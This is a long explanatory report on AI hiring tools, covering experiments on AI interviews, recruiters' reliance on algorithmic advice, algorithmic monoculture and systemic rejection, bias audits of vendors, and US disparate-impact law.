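The second experiment tested the AI interview as a step in ordinary hiring. An advert for a junior software engineer drew nearly 37,000 applications, and 34,493 applicants remained after the researchers removed people who had applied more than once. They randomly assigned 25,536 of them to a process with an AI interview and the rest to one without. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. In the AI group, 19 of the 35 passed the final interview, compared with 12 of the 35 in the other group.

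The result of the second experiment depends on a difference of seven people, despite the huge number of applicants. The estimated gain is 20 percentage points with a standard error of 11.8, so the data are compatible with a gain of more than 40 points or with none. The first experiment, with 140 finalists, is more convincing, but its true gain could also be close to zero.

The recruiters without the report also had help, from a score that measured how well the keywords in a CV matched the job, but so many candidates scored near the maximum that it couldn't identify the best. A tool that beats recruiters who rely on a poor score might not beat recruiters who have time to read each CV. The report did add information that a CV can't provide. About 21% of those who completed the AI interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill on their CV but got the lowest rating for it. An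 outside software developer who checked 60 transcripts agreed with the AI on 96% of such judgements.

Aka and colleagues also report that only a quarter of the applicants invited to the AI interview completed it. Those who did spent about 4,170 hours on it in total, while recruiters saved an estimated 78 hours, so applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour recruiters saved.

In both of these studies, people judged what the AI had collected, but Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human judgement directly in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The AI gave women and applicants from underrepresented racial minorities higher scores than the recruiters did. On a shortlist based on its scores, the share of women would have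 been over 10 percentage points higher and the share of minority applicants over 7 points higher.

The researchers then looked up the applicants' careers a year later. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a job and how senior it was. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their rating of an applicant's first answer influenced their ratings of the rest. This is some of the best evidence for the vendors' claim that people are less reliable judges than algorithms. But finding a job depends on other employers' decisions, and more than 60 of the hundred largest US companies used the same recruitment platform at the time. If some of the applicants' later employers scored them with the same tool, its scores would predict who got hired even if those scores had little to do with ability.

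### Recruiters with and without recommendations

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, whom they can consider or ignore. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies to see how often each approach led to contact with women. Their measure works like an impact ratio, with women's contact rate divided by men's:

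| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who ignored the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Software alone, if its top candidates were contacted automatically | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who considered the recommendations | 0.85 |
| The same recruiters, candidates from the recommended list only | 0.79 |
| The same recruiters, candidates from their own later searches only | 0.88 |

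By this measure the software did worse than the recruiters, and the two together did best. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the software reproduces preferences from when recruiters could see candidates' names and photographs, which Jobindex now hides.

The combination's advantage over recruiters alone is less certain than it looks, because recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill. If they tended to ignore the recommendations for building jobs, where most candidates are men, that would lower the ratio for recruiters alone. A fairer comparison uses only the vacancies for which recruiters considered the recommendations. For those vacancies, the ratio was 0.71 among the software's top candidates and 0.85 among the people recruiters contacted.

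The ratios also use every available CV as the pool, whether or not the person could do the job. A perfect search for electricians would contact more men, because 81% of electricians' CVs belong to men. But this can't explain the whole gap, because men still had the advantage in 85% of the 87 job categories when Kaya and Bogers compared candidates within each one. Women's contact rate was 0.59 times men's among electricians and 1.39 times men's in executive management.

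Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired, so the study can't show whether any of these approaches led to a more balanced workforce. The first author works for Jobindex.

### When people review a tool's advice

The arrangement at Jobindex, in which software recommends and a person decides, is common. The person can correct a biased tool only by disagreeing with its recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do so, using 528 participants who screened CVs alongside a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they went along with it up to 90% of the time. They were online participants with no vacancy to fill, so professional recruiters might disagree with the AI more often.

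Experiments suggest that professionals, too, are easily influenced. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, asked 694 people who screen job applications to assess two invented CVs. The participants trusted advice from a human expert more than advice from an algorithm. Yet when the algorithm recommended the less suitable applicant, they tended to prefer that applicant.

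A more accurate tool may make its reviewers less careful. In *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave recruiters AI recommendations of either higher or lower quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with the worse one, which Dell'Acqua compares to falling asleep at the wheel. Kaya and Bogers note that experienced recruiters were the ones who did better with the worse AI.

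Reviewers can also undo software's correction for gender bias. In a 2019 experiment by Peng and colleagues, which Kaya and Bogers summarise, people chose from software-produced shortlists with equal numbers of men and women. Balancing the lists reduced gender bias for some occupations, but not for those where the people choosing had strong preferences.

Whether reviewers should overrule a tool more often depends on how often they are right when they disagree with it. Suppose a tool makes the right yes-or-no decision for 70% of applicants, a recruiter does so for 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the tool is right in 28% of cases (0.7 × 0.4), and only the recruiter is right in 18% (0.3 × 0.6). When they disagree, the recruiter is therefore right 39% of the time (18 ÷ 46). If she overruled the tool every time she disagreed, accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%. She can improve on the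 tool only if she can tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about, for example because she knows that an illness the tool has no record of caused an applicant's long gap in employment.

The managers whom Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied seem to have been poor at telling when to override the recommendations. The recruiters at Jobindex, by contrast, improved the balance between men and women among the candidates contacted when they overrode them. These findings are compatible because the first study measured how long people stayed in the job and the second measured who got contacted. Recruiters' overrides could make an employer's hiring fairer and its predictions worse, or the opposite, and the employer would have to measure both to know.

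### From one stage to the whole workforce

The experiments make it hard to argue that recruiters are always better than tools. They don't show that tools are always better either, partly because many of the outcomes were people's decisions. Recruiters made the offers at PSG, and a hiring manager passed or failed the finalists at micro1. If a manager underrates quiet candidates, an AI interview that filters them out will raise the pass rate. Job starts, retention and productivity are better measures because they depend less on the opinion of whoever did the hiring. But PSG's retention figures cover only a month, and *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, calls them "short-horizon".

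A rise in offers also means more at PSG than it would at most employers, because the firm always had vacancies and its recruiters could make an offer to anyone they thought good enough. A company with ten vacancies can't hire 12% more people, so it would benefit only if the ten it chose were better than the ten it would have chosen otherwise. The experiment wasn't designed to measure that.

The companies may not be typical. PSG had already tried its AI interviewer before the experiment, and micro1 makes its own. A firm that suspects its tool is useless has little reason to let researchers test it and publish the result. The type of job matters too. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that current voice AI is probably best suited to structured roles with many applicants. Aka and colleagues regard their results as the upper end of what an AI interview can achieve, because CVs reveal least about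 junior candidates.

Finally, a gain measured only among people who reach one stage can hide the loss of good applicants earlier. Jabarian and Henkel's main figures count every applicant assigned to the AI, including those who refused to talk to it, so they already include any harm from refusals. The pass rates in micro1's second experiment cover only finalists, so they don't show how many good applicants were among the three-quarters who never completed the AI interview.

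In Avery and colleagues' experiment, the AI scored women higher than recruiters did, but applicants first had to record their answers without an interviewer. Requiring a recording reduced the share who continued by 45 percentage points compared with having no interview, while a live online interview reduced it by 17. The recording put off some of the best-qualified applicants, and women were about 5 points less likely than men to complete it. If 42% of men and 37% of women complete it, the tool has to pass women at a rate about 14% higher than men's to offset the difference in dropout.

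## Correlated rejections, scale and inspection

Even if recruiters and a hiring algorithm were equally subjective, learned from equally skewed samples and rewarded fit to the same degree, they would still differ in scale. A recruiter usually works for one employer, while a vendor can sell the same model, or similar ones, to hundreds. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used HireVue's algorithms. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms. A mistake in a shared model can count against an applicant at every employer that uses it, while a recruiter's mistake may keep her from only one job. But someone who finds the mistake in a shared model may be able to correct it for everyone at once.

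### When a better algorithm leaves employers worse off

Sharing an algorithm can hurt employers too, even if the algorithm is more accurate than their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms go in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank candidates using its own recruiters, whose errors are unrelated to those of the other firm's recruiters, or using an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

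If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second gets the second name on the shared list. If both use recruiters, it often gets its own first choice, because the other firm preferred someone else. Let $\pi$ and $\sigma$ be two independent, equally accurate rankings, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the values of the candidates that $\pi$ puts first and second. The proof requires that

$$E[\pi_1 - \pi_2 \mid \pi_1 \neq \sigma_1] > 0.$$

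The proof requires that when two lists disagree about who is best, the first name on a list is still worth more, on average, than the second. It also requires that the firm hiring second does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, since the rival then leaves better people behind. Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose whatever the other does, even though both firms would be better off keeping their recruiters.

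Imagine three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking less likely, by a factor of 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm. Recruiters then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is:

| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
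|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gains by switching to the algorithm whatever its rival does, but once both have switched, each gets 6.18 instead of 6.21. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow all the traffic.

The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first 61% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a closely related model and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". The result also depends on recruiters making unrelated errors. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider that implausible, although Raghavan also co-wrote the original proof. They point out that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate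 people with a non-native accent. The vendors' point about human faults helps them here, because if recruiters everywhere have the same prejudices, human hiring is already partly a monoculture.

### An arbitrary rule at many employers

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, ask whether it is wrong to reject an applicant arbitrarily, meaning in a way that doesn't serve even the employer's own aims. Their example is a manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. They argue that a single such rejection doesn't wrong the applicant. If it did, the employer would owe a stranger a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently, which would be odd. Rejecting her because of her race does wrong her, but not because it is arbitrary. An employer may also wrong her by breaking a promise about the criteria it will use.

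Creel and Hellman think the position changes when many employers use the same arbitrary rule. A model can easily learn such a rule from an accident in its data. If the few Williams College graduates in a training sample happened to be terrible employees, the model may mark down everyone else from Williams. Those graduates lose one opportunity if a single employer uses the model, but a large share of the jobs they could do if most employers use it or use different models trained on the same data. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and a rule that doesn't help the employers can't provide one. Even a useful rule might not be sufficient justification if it shuts the same people out widely enough. The usual fairness measures wouldn't reveal the problem, because they compare groups such as men and women, not graduates of one college with everyone else.

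They propose adding randomness, which would deliberately restore some of the inconsistency that vendors offer to remove. Several models can be about equally accurate and still reject different people. One may reject Alice and another may reject Juan, though both are qualified. If the software picks one of these models at random for each decision, Alice and Juan both have a chance at every employer, with little or no loss of accuracy.

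### Adverse impact that pooled figures hid

Researchers long had little data on this debate because they could rarely follow one applicant across several employers. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, the vendor that scored applicants by how they played online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The models recommended 58.2% of applicants for the average position. The researchers don't know what each employer did with the recommendations, but they think a person rarely looked at applicants who weren't recommended, because each position drew about 2,400 applications on average.

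Across all the records, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White people and 52.5% of those from Black people. That impact ratio of 0.90 gives little cause for concern, but a pooled ratio can hide large gaps in particular jobs. For example, if 100 Black and 100 White people apply for a warehouse job and the same numbers apply for a finance job, a vendor's models might recommend 70 Black and 50 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 Black and 50 White applicants for the finance job. The overall ratio would be 1.0, because the models recommended half of each group, but the ratio for the finance job would be 0.6.

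The researchers therefore tested each position separately, wherever at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for running so many tests:

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
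| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions as often as the most favoured group, they would have recommended about 40,800 more applications. Black applicants faced adverse impact in about 17% of computing and mathematical positions, compared with 3% of sales positions. Gaps between men and women were rarer. About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, so the true number of affected positions is probably higher.

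These gaps arose even though the games didn't use names or CVs and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Perhaps the applicants differed from the people the company had used to check its model.

In their summary for Stanford HAI, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers write that such tools "increase racial bias". The study can't establish an increase, because it has no record of how recruiters would have treated the same applicants. It also has no measure of how well those applicants would have done the job, so it can't show how much of a gap reflects unequal treatment of equally qualified people. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose measuring disparities among similarly qualified people, using the same method for recruiters and software. Doing that here would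 require information about qualifications that the pymetrics records lack.

### How often people failed everywhere

Systemic rejection means that every employer a person applies to rejects them. In the pymetrics study, applicants were systemically rejected if the models recommended them for none of the positions they applied for. Only 16% of applicants applied for more than one position. Of the 35,712 who applied for exactly four, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4%, or about 20 people, of the 522 who applied for ten.

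If four employers each rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, only about 3% (0.418⁴) would be rejected by all four. This calculation makes the 10% look worse than it is, because it ignores that some positions are much harder to get than others. Suppose half of the applicants apply for four positions that each reject 20%, and the other half apply for four that each reject 63.6%. The average rejection rate is still 41.8%, but about 8% of applicants, or (0.2⁴ + 0.636⁴) / 2, are rejected by all four.

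Bommasani and colleagues avoid this problem by using each position's actual rate. If $N$ people apply for the same number of positions each, $A_i$ is the set that person $i$ applied for, and $s_j$ is the share of applicants whom the model recommended for position $j$, their baseline is

$$P_{\text{baseline}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\prod_{j \in A_i}(1-s_j).$$

The observed rate of systemic rejection was higher than this baseline for every number of applications, by far more than chance would explain.

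Applicants got the same score from employers that shared a model, but few people applied to two such employers, so most of the excess must have another source. Employers with different models still used results from the same games. Applicants could play only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused their results for each new application, so someone who played badly one afternoon was stuck with the result for most of a year. Separate interviews protect against this kind of bad luck, because an applicant who is ill for one can recover before the next.

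### Do separate recruiters reject the same people?

Bommasani and colleagues think the excess may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening. Their evidence about ordinary hiring comes from the 83,000 invented applications that Kline and colleagues sent to 108 large US companies. Bommasani's team treated applications with the same name, sex, age group and a few other traits as coming from one person. Of the 318 "people" who had applied for four jobs, 28.9% heard from no employer, compared with the 33.3% expected if employers had decided independently. Across all numbers of applications per person, the results fitted independent decisions well.

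This is weak evidence about real applicants, because Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be equally strong. Real applicants differ, and recruiters who have never met may all reject someone with no relevant experience. The earlier example could have two kinds of applicant instead of two kinds of position: strong ones, whom each employer rejects 20% of the time, and weak ones, whom each rejects 63.6% of the time. All four employers would again reject about 8% of applicants, although none would know what the others had decided. The paper's baseline would now be only 3%, because it accounts for differences between positions but not between applicants.

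Employers wouldn't have to agree closely. Suppose four employers each score applicants on a bell curve and reject the lowest 41.8%. If any two employers' scores correlate at 0.3, all four will reject about 9% of applicants. By Campion's figure, highly trained people who rate the same applications agree at about 0.60. Recruiters at different companies look for different things and probably agree less, but 0.3 seems plausible.

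Bommasani and colleagues list other differences between the two sets of data. Kline and colleagues counted contacts from employers, which about a quarter of their invented applicants received, while about half of the real applicants passed the pymetrics screen. The invented applicants sought entry-level jobs in the United States, while the real ones applied for jobs up to director level around the world. Some of the 108 companies may also have used screening software. A better comparison would follow the same real applicants through separate recruiters at several employers. Until someone does that, nobody can say whether pymetrics' clients turned away the same people more often than their own recruiters would have.

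### Applying more widely

To find out whether the rejected applicants would have done better elsewhere, the researchers drew 1,000 people at random and asked pymetrics to run them through its other models. This produced results for 939 people on 495 models. Everyone was recommended by at least 52 of the models, or about 11%.

Nobody applies for every job, so for each person the researchers then kept only the models that had screened some of the same applicants as the models that person had faced. This left an average of 145 models per person, compared with the 1.23 each had faced. With models drawn at random from this set, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. So pymetrics didn't shut these people out for good, but some would have had to apply much more widely to be recommended. Even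 then, a recommendation only meant that a recruiter might look at the application.

Hedden and Raghavan question whether monoculture leaves more people without work. The number of jobs stays the same, so the number of people without one does too. If two firms each hire one of three candidates and all rankings are equally likely, a given candidate misses out in two of the six possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is a third in both cases. They also think passing a screen is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, which is a serious objection to treating the 10% as people shut out of work.

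However, the same level of unemployment can mean ten people out of work for five years or fifty people out of work for one year each, and long unemployment is especially damaging to health and finances. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will change its rankings as people gain experience and qualifications, and that a set of separate algorithms may also reject the same people year after year. Their first point is more convincing for a tool that reads CVs than for one that scores games, since a new qualification may not improve how someone plays.

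They accept that employers as a group can learn less under monoculture. When they simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms with separate rankings hired better people than firms sharing one ranking of the same accuracy. A shared ranking that averaged all the separate ones did best, though building one might cost too much. They worry more about exploration. In another simulation, people took turns choosing whichever of two options had the better record. People failed to identify the better option more often when everyone saw one shared record than when several groups kept their own, because a single unlucky run could put everyone off the better option. Komiyama and Noda's firms, which shared their records of past hires, got stuck in much the same way.

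### Inspecting and correcting a model

The best argument for software here is that people can test it in ways they can't test a recruiter. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision. An investigator can run the model, change one fact about the applicant and run it again, even if the model is too complex to predict from its code. A recruiter given the same test would remember the first version, and she may not know her own reasons or may lie about them.

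They distinguish the screener, which scores applicants, from the trainer, which builds the screener from past data. Investigators with full records can examine both. Suppose a model recommends few women for a sales job. An investigator can retrain it to predict sales instead of managers' ratings. If the gap disappears, the choice of target variable caused it. If it doesn't, she can change the features or the training sample, and check whether the women who applied had less experience. Good records also show each time a person overruled the model.

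The pymetrics simulation shows how algorithms can be easier to inspect than recruiters, since no researcher could have had 495 recruiters each assess the same 939 people afresh. Algorithms can also be easier to correct, because an engineer can change a shared model for everyone who uses it, while an employer with a hundred prejudiced managers has to change how each of them behaves.

But a single vendor may supply many models. The pymetrics data contain 555, and correcting one would leave the others unchanged. Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use, makes a similar point in defending *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company told the court in November that two different companies built the three disputed features using different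 data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. If that is right, Workday's customers are less of a monoculture than their number suggests, but no single correction would reach all of them.

Kleinberg and colleagues' argument also depends on someone keeping the data and the model and letting investigators examine them. Without rules requiring this, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Vendors have commercial reasons to refuse, because their code and methods are trade secrets. Under their agreement with pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues were free to publish, but the company could have confidential information removed first. They could not share the data and had to delete it within a day of the agreement's end, so other researchers can't get it from them to check the results. Bommasani and colleagues know of no practical way to get similar records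 from other vendors, and they fear that their findings will make vendors less willing to volunteer any. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU did for very large online platforms in 2022.

Outsiders can therefore find human recruiters easier to test than software. Kline and colleagues could send companies invented applications without access to their files, but inventing a convincing applicant is much harder when somebody has to play a dozen games. Applicants have even less access. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday, and each must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI did so.

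Employers could ask for these tests themselves, but many may not see the need. In the opinion piece *AI is reinventing hiring*, MIT management professor Castilla argues that people find it harder to challenge an algorithm's ranking than a manager's judgement because the ranking has an "aura of neutrality". He offers no measurements, but his view fits the experiment in which people often followed a racially biased AI. A client that believed pymetrics's claim to be free of ethnic bias had little reason to ask for the figures for its own vacancies. Outside researchers published the results for each position only in 2026, more than three years after the last application in the data.

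## Judging a vendor against a realistic alternative

An employer has to decide whether to compare a vendor's figures with its own present hiring process, an improved version of that process, another algorithm, or an ideal process that never makes a mistake. This choice can reverse the employer's judgment of the tool, even when everyone agrees on the tool's results.

### Four comparisons, four verdicts

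Suppose a vendor can show that its tool's scores correlate with job performance at 0.30. Of two applicants chosen at random, the higher scorer will then be the better worker about 60% of the time. Using the 2022 estimates by Sackett and colleagues for other selection methods, the verdicts are:

| What the tool is up against | Validity | Picks the better of two applicants | The tool looks |
|---|---|---|---|
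| Present process: unstructured interviews | 0.19 | 56% | Better |
| Improved process: structured interviews | 0.42 | 64% | Worse |
| Another algorithm: a background questionnaire scored by formula | 0.38 | 62% | Worse |
| An ideal process | 1.00 | 100% | Far worse |

This tool predicts job performance better than unstructured interviews, which is a weak achievement. It predicts performance less well than work samples (validity of 0.33) and tests of general mental ability (0.31).

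A vendor's tool has to be compared with an improved human process that the employer could actually run. Structured interviews take too long for a first round, so a fair comparison for a screening tool might be a short written work sample that recruiters mark using a guide. Both methods should also apply to the same stage of hiring. A screening tool replaces someone who reads CVs, so its advantage over an interviewer may be irrelevant.

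The present process is still worth measuring, because an employer can rule out any tool that doesn't beat it. Comparing a tool with another algorithm helps an employer that has already decided to buy one, but a vendor can choose a weak competitor for the comparison. Comparing it with an ideal process shows how many good applicants the tool still rejects, but doesn't help an employer choose, because no ideal process is available.

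### What vendors disclosed in 2019

When Raghavan and colleagues reviewed 18 vendors in 2019, they followed every link on the vendors' websites, read the white papers and watched the webinars. They didn't ask for demonstrations, so vendors may have told their clients more. Fifteen of the 18 mentioned bias, but some of them meant the bias of human recruiters. Only seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance in their own assessments, and three of those named the four-fifths rule.

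Evidence of validity was scarcer. Of the three vendors that gave any details, pymetrics had a small case study, Koru partly described its validation, and Good&Co had several fairly rigorous studies. Good&Co also published an audit of how scores differed between groups. But the studies and audit covered only its personality questionnaire. Good&Co published no evidence for the algorithm that clients would have relied on, which used the answers to recommend people for "culture fit".

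The law may help explain why vendors said more about selection rates than about validity. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer must validate a selection procedure only if it has a disparate impact. If a vendor keeps its impact ratios above 0.8, its clients therefore have little legal need to show that the tool works, although they may still want evidence that it does.

### What vendors publish now

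Some vendors now publish much more. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares Match Score, Eightfold.ai's commercial hiring model, with nine general-purpose language models. All four authors work for Eightfold. They used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, and removed names and contact details from the CVs. They counted a candidate as successful if the employer had taken the application further, for example to an on-site interview or an offer.

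Match Score rated a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one in 85% of random pairs, compared with 77% for the best language models. Its lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957, while the language models' lowest ratios ranged from 0.640 to 0.809. When the researchers divided the groups further by sex, Match Score's lowest ratio was 0.906, and every language model's lowest ratio was below 0.8.

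This is useful evidence for an employer choosing between Match Score and an off-the-shelf chatbot of that period. It doesn't show that Match Score is better than recruiters, because the study has no human baseline. The data include employers' decisions about the same candidates, so Anzenberg and colleagues could have provided a partial baseline by calculating the impact ratios of those decisions, but they don't report those ratios.

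Using employers' decisions to measure accuracy also gives Match Score an advantage. Eightfold trained the model on earlier hiring data, so it had learned to predict this kind of decision, while the language models got only a CV, a job description and instructions. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings before deciding, the ratings may have influenced the outcomes they predicted. A model could also do well on this measure by reproducing employers' prejudices.

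The impact ratios depend on the cut-off too. Anzenberg and colleagues counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above the model's median, and Match Score selected more than 60% of most groups. Few employers interview that large a share of applicants. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. If 50% of group A passes the cut-off, about 42% of group B does, and the ratio of 0.84 satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the cut-off is raised so that only 5% of group A passes, about 3.3% of group B does, and the ratio falls to 0.65, which fails the rule.

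In ManpowerGroup's test of a typical ranking system, published in August 2026, Yashwant and colleagues used nine measures of fairness and accuracy, each with a verdict of pass, investigate or fail. Measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking, and of how good the ranking was, gave borderline results. One of these results arose even for the neutral CVs, which had no added sign of group membership. The method reports every result against two thresholds, a strict one for researchers and a relaxed one for executives and lawyers, so a buyer should ask which threshold a "pass" refers to. Like Eightfold's study, this one did not measure how recruiters would have ranked the same people.

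Workday, whose recruiting software most large US companies use, mostly offers assurances. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare applicants' qualifications with the employer's requirements and aren't trained to use or identify race, age or disability. It also announced two outside accreditations for responsible AI development. But a tool that ignores race can still have a disparate impact, and accreditation of a company's development process needn't include results for any client's applicants.

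Vendors can include a human comparison if they want to, as the experiments on micro1's platform did.

### A worked comparison

A hypothetical employer shows why a vendor's own figures aren't enough. It has 900 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 40% of each group would do the job well. It can interview 455 of them and is considering four ways to choose: having its recruiters read CVs, as they do now; a short work sample scored against a marking guide; a vendor's tool; and the same tool, adjusted by the vendor to narrow the gap between groups.

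| | Recruiters read CVs | Work sample | Tool | Adjusted tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance from group A | 225 | 220 | 234 | 225 |
| Advance from group B | 230 | 235 | 221 | 230 |
| Impact ratio | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Good workers among the 455 | 254 | 314 | 340 | 338 |
| Validity | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Good workers rejected, group A | 65% | 58% | 50% | 53% |
| Good workers rejected, group B | 68% | 59% | 60% | 58% |
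| Cost of screening | $5,700 | $22,800 | $6,900 | $7,900 |

The vendor can truthfully report that its tool passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.85, but the recruiters' ratio on the same applicants is 0.92. Replacing the recruiters with the tool would give group B nine fewer interviews and group A nine more. If the vendor claimed that its tool was at least as fair as the recruiters, these selection rates would contradict it.

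The tool finds many more good workers than the recruiters do, 340 against 254. It also advances more good workers from group B, 160 against 128. Group B gets fewer interviews overall because the tool advances far fewer of the group's weaker applicants. With the recruiters, a good worker from group B is 3 percentage points more likely to be wrongly rejected than an equally good worker from group A. With the tool, that gap grows to 10 points, because the tool helps good workers from group A even more.

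An employer that compared only the recruiters and the original tool would have to choose between fairness and accuracy. The adjusted tool largely removes the need to choose. It finds only two fewer good workers than the original, has the same impact ratio as the recruiters, and rejects a smaller share of good workers from group B than either the recruiters or the original tool.

The work sample treats the groups most alike, with a difference of only 1 point in wrongful rejections. But it finds 24 fewer good workers than the adjusted tool and, at $12 an application, costs nearly $15,000 more. The table also leaves out applicants' time, which would total 950 hours if each spent half an hour on the work sample. An employer could reasonably choose either the work sample or the adjusted tool.

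The tool costs $1 per application, plus $5,000 for validation and checks, and the checks take up more of the budget than the computing. Anzenberg and colleagues estimated that a language model could assess 1,000 applications for between $0.80 and $21. A vendor's quote may look cheap because it leaves out the cost of testing whether the tool works well.

### The comparison built into US law

In a US disparate-impact case, the plaintiff first shows a substantial gap between groups. The employer then defends the procedure as job-related, usually with evidence of validity. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

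Each step involves a different comparison: one group with another, the tool's scores with the work, and the tool with something else the employer could have used. A plaintiff could even point to the recruiters the tool replaced as the alternative, if they chose staff as well as the tool does and produced a smaller gap between groups.

In the invented example, the original tool's ratio of 0.85 doesn't settle whether there is a disparity. With this many applicants, a gap as large as the tool's (26% against 22.1%) would occur by chance slightly less than one time in twenty, so a plaintiff could argue that it is real. The recruiters' gap (25% against 23%) could easily be due to chance. The employer would have a strong defence of the tool, because its validity of 0.40 is high. The plaintiff's best argument would be that the adjusted version finds almost as many good workers with a smaller gap.

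A vendor can search for such an alternative by building and testing many versions of its model. If $V(f)$ is the validity of version $f$, $R(f)$ its impact ratio and $V^*$ the highest validity that any version achieves, the vendor can look for the version that solves

$$\max_f R(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(f) \ge V^* - \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the loss of validity the employer will accept. In the example, accepting a loss of 0.01 raises the impact ratio from 0.85 to 0.92. The vendor should confirm the result on applicants it didn't use in the search, since the best of several hundred versions may look fair partly by luck.

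The law limits how a vendor may close the gap. The US Employment Service once reported scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery as percentiles within each ethnic group, so a Black applicant was ranked only against other Black applicants. A National Academy of Sciences study recommended keeping this system because minority applicants would otherwise be wrongly rejected more often. The Justice Department challenged the practice in 1986 as disparate treatment, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibited it. Vendors now use race and sex while building and testing a model, but the finished model doesn't take them as inputs. Raghavan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no court challenge to this approach.

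### Federal agencies have withdrawn

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. Executive Order 14281 directs agencies to give such claims low priority and declares a policy of eliminating this kind of liability as far as possible, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that an internal memo instructed EEOC staff to close nearly all charges based solely on unintentional discrimination by the end of September 2025. The workers were to receive letters giving them 90 days to sue.

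On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further and concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. Its own reading would change all three steps. As quoted by Religion Clause (2026), a legal blog, the office presumes that employment practices are job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. Plaintiffs would have to show that the practice itself caused the gap and that an available alternative would be "equally effective".

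Under that reading, the vendor in the invented example might never have to show that its tool has a validity of 0.40. The adjusted tool might not count as an alternative, because it finds 338 good workers instead of 340. Requiring exactly equal results would make a search for fairer models much less useful to plaintiffs, even when the loss in performance is too small for an employer to notice.

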